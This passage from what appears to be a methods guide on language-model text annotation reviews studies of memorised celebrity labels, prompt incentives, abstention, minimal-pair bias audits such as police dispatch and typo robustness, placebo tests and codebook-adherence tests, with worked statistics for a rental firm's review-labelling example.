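Older tests of social bias found a similar gap. BBQ, as described in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), has more than 58,000 questions about social groups. Each has one version where the text gives the answer and another where it doesn't, so the right answer is "Unknown". On a German version, *GG-BBQ* (2025) found that the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, did best of those tested when the text gave the answer, but not when it didn't.

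Luna's errors also varied between groups of people. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who had steady public attention over the year and 7.3 points for those who had a single month of fame. It was 26.5 points for musicians, 23.6 for politicians and 13.9 for film and television figures. A researcher who used Luna to compare how often articles mention the jobs of politicians and actors could therefore find a difference that isn't in the articles.

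### True labels that fail the task

Luna assigned 359 occupations, age brackets and countries to famous names in texts that didn't state them, and 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity: 163 of 167 occupations, 124 of 125 age brackets and all 67 countries. The accuracy is high because Luna filled in facts about very well-known people.

These labels would have a precision of 98.6% if checked against Wikidata, but their precision is zero when checked against the texts. The Wikidata check would also rank the models in the wrong order, because Luna would get credit for hundreds of correct values that Claude and Gemini had properly left blank.

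A name is part of the text, so "Sheryl Crow" may be enough to imply the occupation clearly. Many readers will think of the singer, and in a music magazine they would be right. The study used no human coders, so it is unknown how many people would have given Luna's answer. Whether the name justifies the label depends on what the variable is for. Recognising the name is useful to a researcher who wants to know who appears in the news. But if the researcher wants to know how often articles mention a woman's profession, the remembered label makes the count wrong even when the article is about the singer. The choir texts describe ordinary people who share a celebrity's name, and for them the label would usually be false as well as unsupported.

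### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song then added one of three sentences to the prompt. One was a threat that experts would check the labels and that the project would remove annotators with low accuracy. Another was the promise of a bonus for every label that was a specific category rather than "cannot_determine". The third was an instruction to work as fast as possible.

They measured the effect as a difference in differences. If *F* is the rate of remembered labels for famous names and *S* is the rate for synthetic ones, the effect of the threat on occupation is

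$$(F_{\text{threat}} - S_{\text{threat}}) - (F_{\text{standard}} - S_{\text{standard}}) = 25.7 - 17.0 = 8.7 \text{ points.}$$

The table gives *F* − *S* for Luna on the silent texts, in percentage points. Its last two rows show the safeguards discussed below.

| Prompt | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Speed | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
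| Reward | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder about namesakes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name masked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward raised the figure for occupation by 12.4 points, which isn't very surprising, since rewarding specific categories is close to telling the model to guess. The threat is more worrying because a careful analyst might write a similar one. It requires accuracy without defining it, and Luna's extra labels were accurate in the everyday sense, since 97.6% of its labels under the threat were true of the celebrity. Neither the reward nor the threat had a noticeable effect on these fields in Claude or Gemini. Under every incentive, each model overrode texts that contradicted its memory in at most 0.1% of cases.

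Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that threats and tips had no meaningful effect on models' overall performance on difficult academic tests, although results on individual questions could vary widely. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a threat can change whether a model answers even though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When the text gives no answer, the only decision is whether to answer.

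### Leadership ratings

Another part of the audit presented the texts as notes about job applicants and also asked the models to rate each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Some notes mentioned only leisure interests, such as baking bread and adopting a rescue dog.

With those sparse notes, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22. Gemini's average for ordinary names was only 1.08, so its increase was about a quarter of that. Gemini's increase replicated in the 695 groups kept for testing, but Luna's fell to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5, whatever the name.

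Gemini had never assigned an occupation from memory when the text did not state one, so its result here suggests that a model can correctly abstain when choosing categories and still give ratings that are affected by a name. This may be because the rating scale had no "cannot determine" option. A firm that asks for a noise score from 1 to 10 instead of a label creates the same problem.

Luna's ratings also changed when the note mentioned that an applicant with an ordinary name had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport. The rating rose by 0.19 points on sparse notes and fell by 0.25 on detailed ones, with no obvious good reason for either change.

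The size of the memory effect also depended on the setting. A famous name made Luna give the remembered occupation 17.0 points more often on the earlier texts, but only 4.4 points more often on sparse applicant notes. Both kinds of text lacked information about occupation, so neither number is a general error rate for the model.

### A reminder and a mask

The reminder warned that the person might share a name with a public figure and told the model to label "only what the text says about this person". The mask replaced the name with a placeholder. Either one reduced Luna's memory shortcuts to zero and kept accuracy on occupation, age and country at 99% or higher when the text stated them.

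The reminder's result is more impressive because the famous name was still in the text. Masking was almost certain to close the gap, since the texts with famous and synthetic names are identical once the names are masked.

When pronouns in the text indicated the person's gender, Luna labelled it correctly 85.9% of the time without a safeguard and 77.7% with the reminder. Unnecessary abstention rose from 8.0% to 11.2%, which explains less than half of the drop, so the reminder apparently also led to more wrong answers. Masking raised accuracy to 100% for all three models by leaving the pronouns as the only clue. However, it also removes names, which some projects may want to use as evidence of gender.

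An analyst can also label every text twice, with and without the name, and check where the labels differ. This check flagged 12.5% of Luna's items, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's, with false alarms on at most 1% of texts that supported a label. It doubles the number of model calls, but can be run on a sample to find out whether names are affecting the labels.

Masking works less well on real documents because they contain more identifying clues. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind masked financial news in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a company. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites a study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor instructions to ignore later information stopped a model from recalling economic data.

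Masking can also hide information the analyst needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, point out that 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company. With names and numbers masked, the two announcements look the same. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from company conference calls and found that its estimates predicted actual downgrades less well when the transcripts were masked. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so memory of the outcomes is unlikely to explain the difference.

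A more drastic approach is to mask names before training a model. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same text, one with names and one with placeholders. On a set of factual questions with retrieved passages, the masked version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 44.9% and abstained on 19% of the questions, while the ordinary version scored 35.7% and abstained on 11%. The software that found the names missed 10% to 13% of them. A model trained this way should retain little information about celebrities, but it could still associate locks with noise, because masking leaves ordinary words in place.

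### From names to topics

A name is an unusually easy cue to isolate. It refers to one person, an experimenter can swap it without changing anything else, and a program can remove it. A link between two topics has none of these advantages. If the rental firm masked every term for a lock, it could no longer tell whether the guest was praising security.

The gender field in Wang and Song's audit, which they left out of their main measure, is closer to the smart lock case. When a text didn't state a gender, a first name was often the only clue. All three models sometimes relied on it, even for synthetic names, which belonged to no celebrity the models could remember. Claude assigned a gender to 16.9% of synthetic names and Gemini to 9.5%. Luna did so about a third of the time across all names. So the two models that never used a remembered occupation did act on a general association. But first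 names are very strongly associated with gender, and many human coders would accept a name as evidence. This result therefore doesn't show that the models would act on the much weaker link between locks and noise.

Research on semantic leakage looks at associations between topics more directly. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models prompts containing an irrelevant word, such as "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver". For each of 109 prompts, they compared the model's answer with its answer to a prompt without that word, and checked which was closer in meaning to the word. If the word had no effect, the first answer would be closer half the time. By one measure of similarity, it was closer between 67% and 78% of the time, depending on the model.

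Llama models trained to follow instructions had higher leakage rates than the versions without that training. This is some evidence against the idea that instruction training teaches models to ignore such associations, at least when they have to invent a continuation.

An irrelevant word can affect a model's answer about one person even when it describes another. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) told nine models that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food. This kind of leakage occurred in every model, and in four of them it was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person. Chen, West and Gonen also asked for the likely gender of someone who had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store. The share of "female" answers was 34.8% when the place or activity was stereotypically female, compared with 14.2% when the person was only walking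 down the street.

These results make a link between locks and noise more plausible, but the prompts encouraged guessing. Asking for someone's favourite food presupposes that they have one, and asking for their "likely" gender is different from asking what the text supports. Most of the models were also small, and none had a codebook.

In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats, gave them a page of text about the drug, and let them answer "Not enough information to tell". For the key test, they edited 130 pages that named the right disease, making two versions of each. One version replaced the disease with the name of its broader family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". The other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained enough information to answer the question, but three models with 7 to 8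 billion parameters abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the page named the family than when those sentences were deleted. For questions about which species eat or pollinate one another, the difference was 27.7 points.

The smart-lock review may be more like the page that names the disease family than like a text about a choir, because it mentions something related to the label, which could make the question seem answerable when it isn't. But the disease family does narrow down the answer, whereas a lock gives little or no information about noise.

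An instruction to abstain when the page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 14.0 points on pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family and by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact answer. The models abstained more often in general but didn't get much better at telling the pages apart. This result is less hopeful than Luna's response to the reminder, though it comes from much smaller models.

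Asking the model for evidence before a label is another safeguard that doesn't depend on names. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses a prompt for hospital discharge notes that requires the model to look for any text relevant to a field before assigning a value. If it finds nothing, it must answer "not_documented". The rental firm could ask the model to quote the guest's exact words about sound and reject the label if it quoted only the sentence about the lock.

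In real annotation, models also assign unsupported labels to texts that contain no famous names. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports a manual check of 104 labels that a model gave to 20 biomedical passages but that were missing from the reference labels. The texts supported 18 of them, so those were gaps in the reference. Among the other 86, the model over-generalised from the context in 31 cases and took an inference too far in 28, while 11 were cases of "lexical triggering". The sample is tiny, and the check can't show whether the associations came from pretraining.

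### Whether models use the option to abstain

Models often ignore an option to abstain, as the test with invented species names showed, even when they are able to reject every other answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 11.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano. Inability to solve the questions wasn't the main reason, since GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time on questions it had consistently solved when the correct answer was available. In a similar medical test, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, chose "insufficient information" in only 38.2% of cases.

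The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the stated penalty. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points changed error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. When the instruction said explicitly that there might be no valid option, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it could solve was 9.1%, compared with 31.2% when the instruction mentioned only the penalty.

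In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found the same pattern with factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule, which tells a model to answer only if its chance of being right is above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold's small effect weakens the case for stating a penalty in a classification prompt, at least with models of this size.

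An abstention rate of 91% is also far too high for models that got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated questions that models had answered with "Unknown", but removed that option. The models were then right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Abstaining would still have been the right choice under a rule that required 75% confidence.

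An overly cautious classifier misses cases. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared model labels with human ones for Bengali social media posts. On average, the models gave a fallback label such as "No" or "Neutral" to 80% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 they had marked as sarcastic, probably because such meanings are often implicit. A model that defaults to these labels would pass any test made up only of texts that give no answer. The rental firm's test set therefore also needs reviews that support the label "noise" indirectly, like the one from the guest who was grateful for the earplugs.

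## Audits that change one detail of the text

Swapping a famous name for an unknown one is one form of minimal-pair audit. The auditor changes one detail that should not affect the label and gives the model both versions of the text. If the label changes more often than random error would explain, the detail is affecting it. The audit needs no reference labels, so testing one suspected association in one model takes little work.

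### A smart-lock pair

The rental firm could start with these two reviews:

- "The smart lock made the flat feel really secure."
- "The front door made the flat feel really secure."

Neither version mentions sound, so both should get only the label "security". The replacement matters because a front door has its own associations. If the model links doors with slamming, it might add "noise" to both versions, and comparing them would not reveal the effect of the lock. Repeating the test with a doorman or a window catch as the replacement guards against this.

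One pair could mislead, so the firm needs many. It can take real reviews that mention neither locks nor sound and add the first sentence to one copy of each and the second sentence to another copy. Of *n* pairs, let *b* be the number in which only the smart-lock version gets "noise", and *c* the number in which only the other version does. Then

$$\text{rate of changed labels} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{net effect} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

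Suppose that out of 500 pairs, *b* is 30 and *c* is 5. The rate of changed labels is 7%, and the net effect of the lock is 5 percentage points. The net effect is the better measure of an association, because random error changes labels about equally often in both directions and mostly cancels out.

The firm should also include some pairs in which the label ought to change, such as a lock that beeped all night and a lock that didn't, because a model that never changed a label would pass the main test.

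### How many pairs are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired comparisons, which measures how much a result would vary from one sample to another. For yes-or-no labels it is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

In the invented example, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 2.7 to 7.3 points. With the same proportions but only 100 pairs, the interval would run from about zero to 10, too wide to be much use. With 2,000 pairs, it would run from about 3.9 to 6.1.

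The firm can also plan ahead. For an 80% chance of detecting a net effect δ at the usual 5% significance level, when a share *q* of labels changes, it needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. An effect of 5 points with 7% of labels changing takes about 220 pairs. An effect of 2 points with 4% changing takes about 785. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does similar calculations for comparing two models.

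These numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent. Ten reviews with fifty trivial variations each provide less information than 500 different reviews, because a model that makes a mistake on one variation will probably make mistakes on the others. Miller shows how to correct for this by treating related items as a cluster. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

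### Emergency police calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used minimal pairs to audit police dispatch, where a wrong label could send armed officers to the wrong place. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, they asked 11 models to assign invented emergency calls one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger requiring specialists). They instructed the models to judge only the incident.

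The calls came in 15 pairs, five each for religion, race and gender. In the religion pairs, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the race pairs, one caller described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man. Each model labelled each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which produced 19,800 labels in total. The opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", varied between repetitions. The effect of a detail is the difference between the average priorities of the two versions.

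Guey and colleagues calculated this difference for all 330 combinations of model, call and language. Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. The models nearly always gave these the second-highest priority, whoever was involved, and the average absolute difference was 0.015 of a level. The other nine calls were ambiguous, such as reports of someone loitering near a monument or a bag left in a subway station, and their average was 0.207. All 34 differences of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

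We would expect this if associations matter most when the text leaves the label open. The contrast is probably too large, though, because an average that ignores direction counts random shifts as effects, and a model that is unsure between two levels will shift more often for any reason. A third version with a neutral detail, such as a green coat, would have shown how much of the 0.207 comes from uncertainty alone.

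Random error can't easily explain shifts that many models share. When the man who left the bag had a Muslim-coded description, the average priority across the 11 models rose by 0.39 of a level in English and 0.23 in Mandarin. In the call about loitering at a monument, the same kind of detail lowered the average by 0.23 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, mostly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 assigned much lower priorities. Describing a man who followed the caller home as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 in English. So the models weren't simply treating members of a stereotyped group as more dangerous.

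The size of the effects also depended on the language:

| Detail changed | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The overall averages are nearly the same, 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, so they don't show this pattern. An English-only audit would have found about half the gender effect found in Mandarin. But the translator also replaced the streets and institutions with Chinese ones, so the comparison between languages isn't a minimal pair.

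Results varied even more between models than between languages. DeepSeek's average was 0.269, about eight times Llama 4 Maverick's 0.033. The order of the three categories is less certain, because each category includes only three ambiguous calls. Labelling each version of a call 30 times makes the result for that call more precise but doesn't show whether other calls would give the same result.

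### Typing errors

An audit can also change the spelling. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, where "noise" means flawed text, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge bias in other texts. Each text answered a question that invites a stereotype. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is "Who lacked the stamina?" The judge had to decide whether the answer favoured the first person, the second person or neither. A small Llama model wrote the answers to 3,822 prompts, which combined 42 questions with 91 pairs of names.

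The researchers then altered the answers in five ways: typing errors, informal spelling with fillers such as "lol", informal spelling with particles from other varieties of English, missing punctuation and capitals, and a combination of these. They applied each alteration at five strengths and compared each judge's verdicts with its verdicts on the original text. This table shows the changes when about a quarter of the words had typing errors, a level the researchers consider close to real messages.

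| Judge | From neutral to favouring someone | From favouring someone to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

When the four judges are pooled, false findings of bias outnumber lost ones in all 25 conditions, by factors of 2.5 to 9. Judges called roughly half of the undamaged answers neutral, so a surplus of neutral verdicts doesn't explain the imbalance. A few odd questions don't explain it either. With the combined damage, Llama's false findings outnumbered its lost ones on 41 of the 42 questions and equalled them on the other.

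The pooled result is less general than it sounds, because two small judges account for 352 of the 413 false findings in the table. GPT-5.4 was close to balanced, and with the combined damage it lost slightly more findings than it invented. The 25 conditions also reuse the same answers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

"Bias" may be the wrong word for what the judges added, as Ryu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They didn't check whether the person a judge picked was the one the stereotype would target. With the combined damage, 258 of Llama's 288 false findings favoured the second person, and Llama also tended to favour the second person on undamaged text. It seems to have stopped abstaining and defaulted to the second person instead. Ryu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a judge must understand the whole answer to call it neutral but can pick a person from a surviving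 fragment.

The risk for the rental firm is that a small model assigns "none" less often when guests type carelessly. The firm could test this by correcting the spelling in a few hundred reviews and labelling both versions.

### Identical data for different groups

In a placebo test, researchers give a model groups that don't differ and check whether it reports a difference anyway. The name comes from medical trials, in which some patients get a pill with no active ingredient.

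In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?* (May 2026), the mathematician Adam Kucharski described such a test of Microsoft's Copilot. He generated 2,000 survey answers about emotions, labelled them "UK", labelled a copy of them "US" and shuffled the two sets together. When he asked how the countries differed, Copilot described differences in "tone, intensity, and wording style". He then gave it 200 statements about career hopes, with an identical set for each of five countries. Copilot reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, although its own keyword count had just given identical results for every country.

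This is one analyst's demonstration, with one product in its default mode, and he doesn't report how often the result recurs. His question also presupposed a difference. Frailey (2026), in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, repeated the test with the names replaced by "country one", "country two" and so on. Copilot still invented differences and gave the nameless countries the flags of real ones. National stereotypes may have shaped the details of Kucharski's result, but country names evidently weren't necessary for Copilot to invent a difference.

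The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* reports that Copilot's default mode and Gemini Flash 3.5 invented differences, while ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code to examine the file and found the duplicates. Exact copies are therefore a weak test of a model that can run code. Frailey also gave Claude 1,000 different statements with randomly assigned country numbers. Claude reported "real but moderate" differences, which did exist in that file but only by chance.

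All these tests had the model summarise a whole file rather than label each text separately. A model that sees one review at a time can't apply a stereotype about the reviews' group unless the text reveals the group. It can also apply one if the prompt includes other information about the review. Suppose the firm's prompt states whether each flat has a smart lock. To run a placebo test, the firm would submit every review twice, once with "smart lock: yes" and once with "smart lock: no", and compare how often "noise" appears. The two versions form a minimal pair in which the changed detail lies outside the review.

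Shuffling works better than copying for analyses of a whole file. The firm can randomly reassign the "yes" and "no" entries among its reviews many times and repeat the analysis each time. If the difference in the real data is no larger than in most of the shuffled versions, chance is enough to explain it.

### Home surveillance videos

The best-known study of models and police calls before the dispatch audit was *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024). Jain, Calacci and Wilson gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 clips recorded by Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether to call the police. When human annotators saw no crime in a clip, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 11.9% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and Claude 43.0%. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening.

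GPT-4 and Gemini also recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even after Jain and colleagues adjusted for the activity, the time of day and other factors. The prompts didn't mention the neighbourhood. The study used regression instead of minimal pairs, because nobody can change a neighbourhood's residents and keep everything else in a video the same. The factors in the regression explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' answers. Something else in the pictures, such as the style of the houses, could account for the link. The result for GPT-4 also rests on only 257 videos, because the model often refused to answer.

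All three models are now obsolete, though the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses one of the GPT-4 answers as an example. Amazon (2025) announced AI-written descriptions of Ring camera footage and had extended them to more regions by August 2026. Describing activity is a different task from recommending a call to the police, but a description can also contain things the video doesn't show.

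Newer studies check for this more directly. *VESSI* (2026) asked four models about 13 types of crime in 50 videos that contained none, and counted every "yes" as a false alert. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested AI descriptions of 27 British police body-camera recordings. For the system that did best on most measures, 13.6% of the events it reported, such as handcuffing or a search, had no support in the recording. These errors are similar to unsupported labels, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether associations, poor sound or shaky pictures caused them.

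### Details nobody thought to change

A minimal pair tests only the detail the auditor chose. In *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* (Zewe, 2024), Calacci says that a firm might test for bias by skin tone and completely miss a bias by neighbourhood. Likewise, a rental firm that worries about locks might never test balconies.

Models can suggest details to test, as Ravuru and Srivastava's search for patterns did for trained classifiers. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole audit for chatbots that screen job, loan and university applications. One model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might matter. Another step writes two versions of each application, with and without the detail, and a statistical test compares *b* with *c*. The test's threshold gets stricter as the number of proposed details grows.

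Across seven models, the search found known effects of gender and ethnicity, as well as others that earlier manual work hadn't covered. Two Gemma models approved loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the writing was formal. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Finding effects of this size took between 766 and 2,500 applications per detail, in line with the arithmetic above.

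Such a search still misses some biases. It found 85% of those that the researchers secretly planted in a model. It also reports only details that the model rarely cites as a reason, so a firm that wants to find every influence would have to drop that filter. The search can't test a detail that no person or machine proposes. If 2% of the firm's reviews mention a smart lock, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance of including none of those reviews.

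Automatic editing can also change more than the intended detail. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed details for this reason. Even a careful edit can add information. In the dispatch audit's race pairs, one caller described the suspect and the other did not, so the models may have reacted partly to the presence of a description.

A net effect also doesn't measure the error rate on real data. If 200 of the firm's 10,000 reviews mention a smart lock, an effect of 5 points adds about ten "noise" labels. That hardly changes the total, but it could matter a lot to an analyst who compares flats with and without smart locks.

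### Pretraining or later training

Minimal pairs can show that a detail changes a label, but not where the model learned to respond to it. Guey and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small effects of race in their audit, and the labels are consistent with both. Developers may have worked harder to suppress reactions to race than to religious dress, or "Black man" may appear in such varied contexts in the pretraining corpus that it has no strong association with any one label. Guey and colleagues also can't tell from the labels whether calls about a Black suspect got lower priority because safety training overcorrected.

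Running the same pairs on related models gives some indication of which stage of training a bias comes from. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had extra training in reasoning, with a related model trained on example answers. Both had the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions, but not the same ones, so later training probably affects which details influence a model's decisions. To separate its effect from that of pretraining, an auditor would need to run the pairs on one model before and after each stage of training. Outsiders can do this only for open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. A version that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may also need a different prompt, in which case the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of training.

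## Tests of whether models follow the category definitions

Researchers can change the codebook while keeping the text fixed to test whether a model applies the definitions in its prompt or the meaning it learned for the category name in training. This matters because projects define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of two projects that code protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, includes rallies in support of a policy, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A model that used the everyday meaning of "protest" would label these rallies the same way for both projects, and the label would be wrong for one of them.

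### Anonymous and swapped names

The simplest test replaces every category name with a code such as "LABEL_1" and leaves the definitions unchanged. A model that works from the definitions should do about as well as before. Researchers usually compare the results using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower one. In the earlier example, where the "noise" label had a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, F1 is 0.82. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, and weighted F1 gives more weight to categories with more texts.

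For a category *k*, the effect of the name is the difference between the score with the real names and the score with anonymous ones:

$$D_k = F1_k(\text{real names}) - F1_k(\text{anonymous names})$$

The name helps if the difference is above zero. This may be harmless, since a good name summarises its definition. A difference below zero is more worrying, because it suggests that the name's ordinary meaning conflicts with the codebook.

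A harder version of the test swaps the category names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". The correct answer is then the name above the definition that fits the text.

Halterman and Keith ran both tests on BFRS, a codebook with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. The two models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did worse when the category names were anonymous or swapped, so they had relied partly on the names. In another test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" and added a sentence about elephants to the text. They tried all four combinations of original and altered codebook and text. A model should reject the category only when the codebook and the text both mention elephants, and both models did poorly on this test.

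Some of the models' ordinary mistakes fit the same explanation. One model put support for education funding under welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. It also labelled a demonstration a "rally", apparently because that word was in the first sentence of the article. In one comparison, its score rose when the definitions were removed, leaving only the category names.

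Fine-tuning on human labels raised one model's weighted F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But a fine-tuned model learns whatever pattern the labels follow, which may differ from the written definitions.

### Better scores from longer codebooks

More detailed instructions improve labels. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read news reports and assign what one party did to another to one of 15 categories. These categories are hard to assign by matching words. For example, under the codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest and ending one is a concession.

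With only the category names, the models had an average macro F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The models were therefore using the codebook to some extent.

When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the most complete codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed on a subset of 312 reports. Accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%, so the problem would not have shown up in an overall score. Sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the models always chose their most probable output.

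For the same codebook, the weighted F1 was 0.519 with anonymous names and 0.081 with swapped names. A model that ignored the definitions would misclassify, under swapped names, every text it had previously classified correctly. The scores suggest that the models can use definitions when the names are uninformative but mostly follow the names when the two conflict. In one case, the definition of a threat appeared under "aid", but a model still answered "threaten" for a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

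The evidence is weaker than the size of the drop implies. The researchers renamed the entries but left the original names in the general instructions and in some definitions, so the prompts contradicted themselves. They accept that their results don't isolate the effect of familiar names. They also didn't test human coders, who might well be confused by a codebook that calls a threat "aid".

### The model's own idea of toxicity

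Another approach is to ask a model to define a category. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied toxic and hateful comments, for which definitions vary widely. Their summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), explains that "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

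One study asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how close each explanation was in meaning to the official definition for each of six datasets. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41. Accuracy did not rise with any of three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts. The calculation adjusts for differences between datasets but not between models, so the correlation might arise because more capable models are better at both explaining and labelling.

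Better prompts left most mistakes uncorrected. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt refinement corrected, on average, 34.8% of the labels that were wrong when the prompt contained only the category name. They corrected 20.8% of the wrong labels for which the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Guessing at random between two labels would correct half of the wrong ones, but it would also make half of the right ones wrong. Adding the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

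The models responded to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a definition from another dataset, the share of texts the models labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions and 13 points too high with the broadest. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a firm could not tell from the confidence scores that its prompt contained the wrong definition.

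One of the wrong definitions, for hate speech in comments on Fox News articles, gave 82.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the right ones. It may have been closer to the concept of toxicity the models had learned. It may also have been closer to how the human coders actually labeled the texts, in which case some of the models' apparent errors came from following a definition that the coders had not followed.

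### Five steps to find the source of an error

The second possibility is plausible because coders often learn unwritten rules. In a project on how national leaders claim credit after EU summits, coders reached an agreement score of 0.78 after several rounds of training, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who, like a language model, had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

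Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, report those figures and propose an audit to separate faults in the model from faults in the codebook or the reference labels. It has five steps:

1. **Screen the categories.** The model labels a development sample that human coders have already labelled. The researchers pick out the category with the lowest F1, provided that it is clearly below the next lowest. They also pick out the one with the largest gap between precision and recall, if chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.
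2. **Locate the confusions.** A confusion matrix, which counts how often texts from each category receive each label, shows where the errors go.
3. **Attribute each error.** The researchers read five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook and decide what went wrong.
4. **Revise the codebook.** They change only entries in which the same fault explains most of the cases they read, and make one change at a time.
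5. **Test on held-out texts.** These are texts that played no part in the diagnosis. The model and all its settings stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the codebook.

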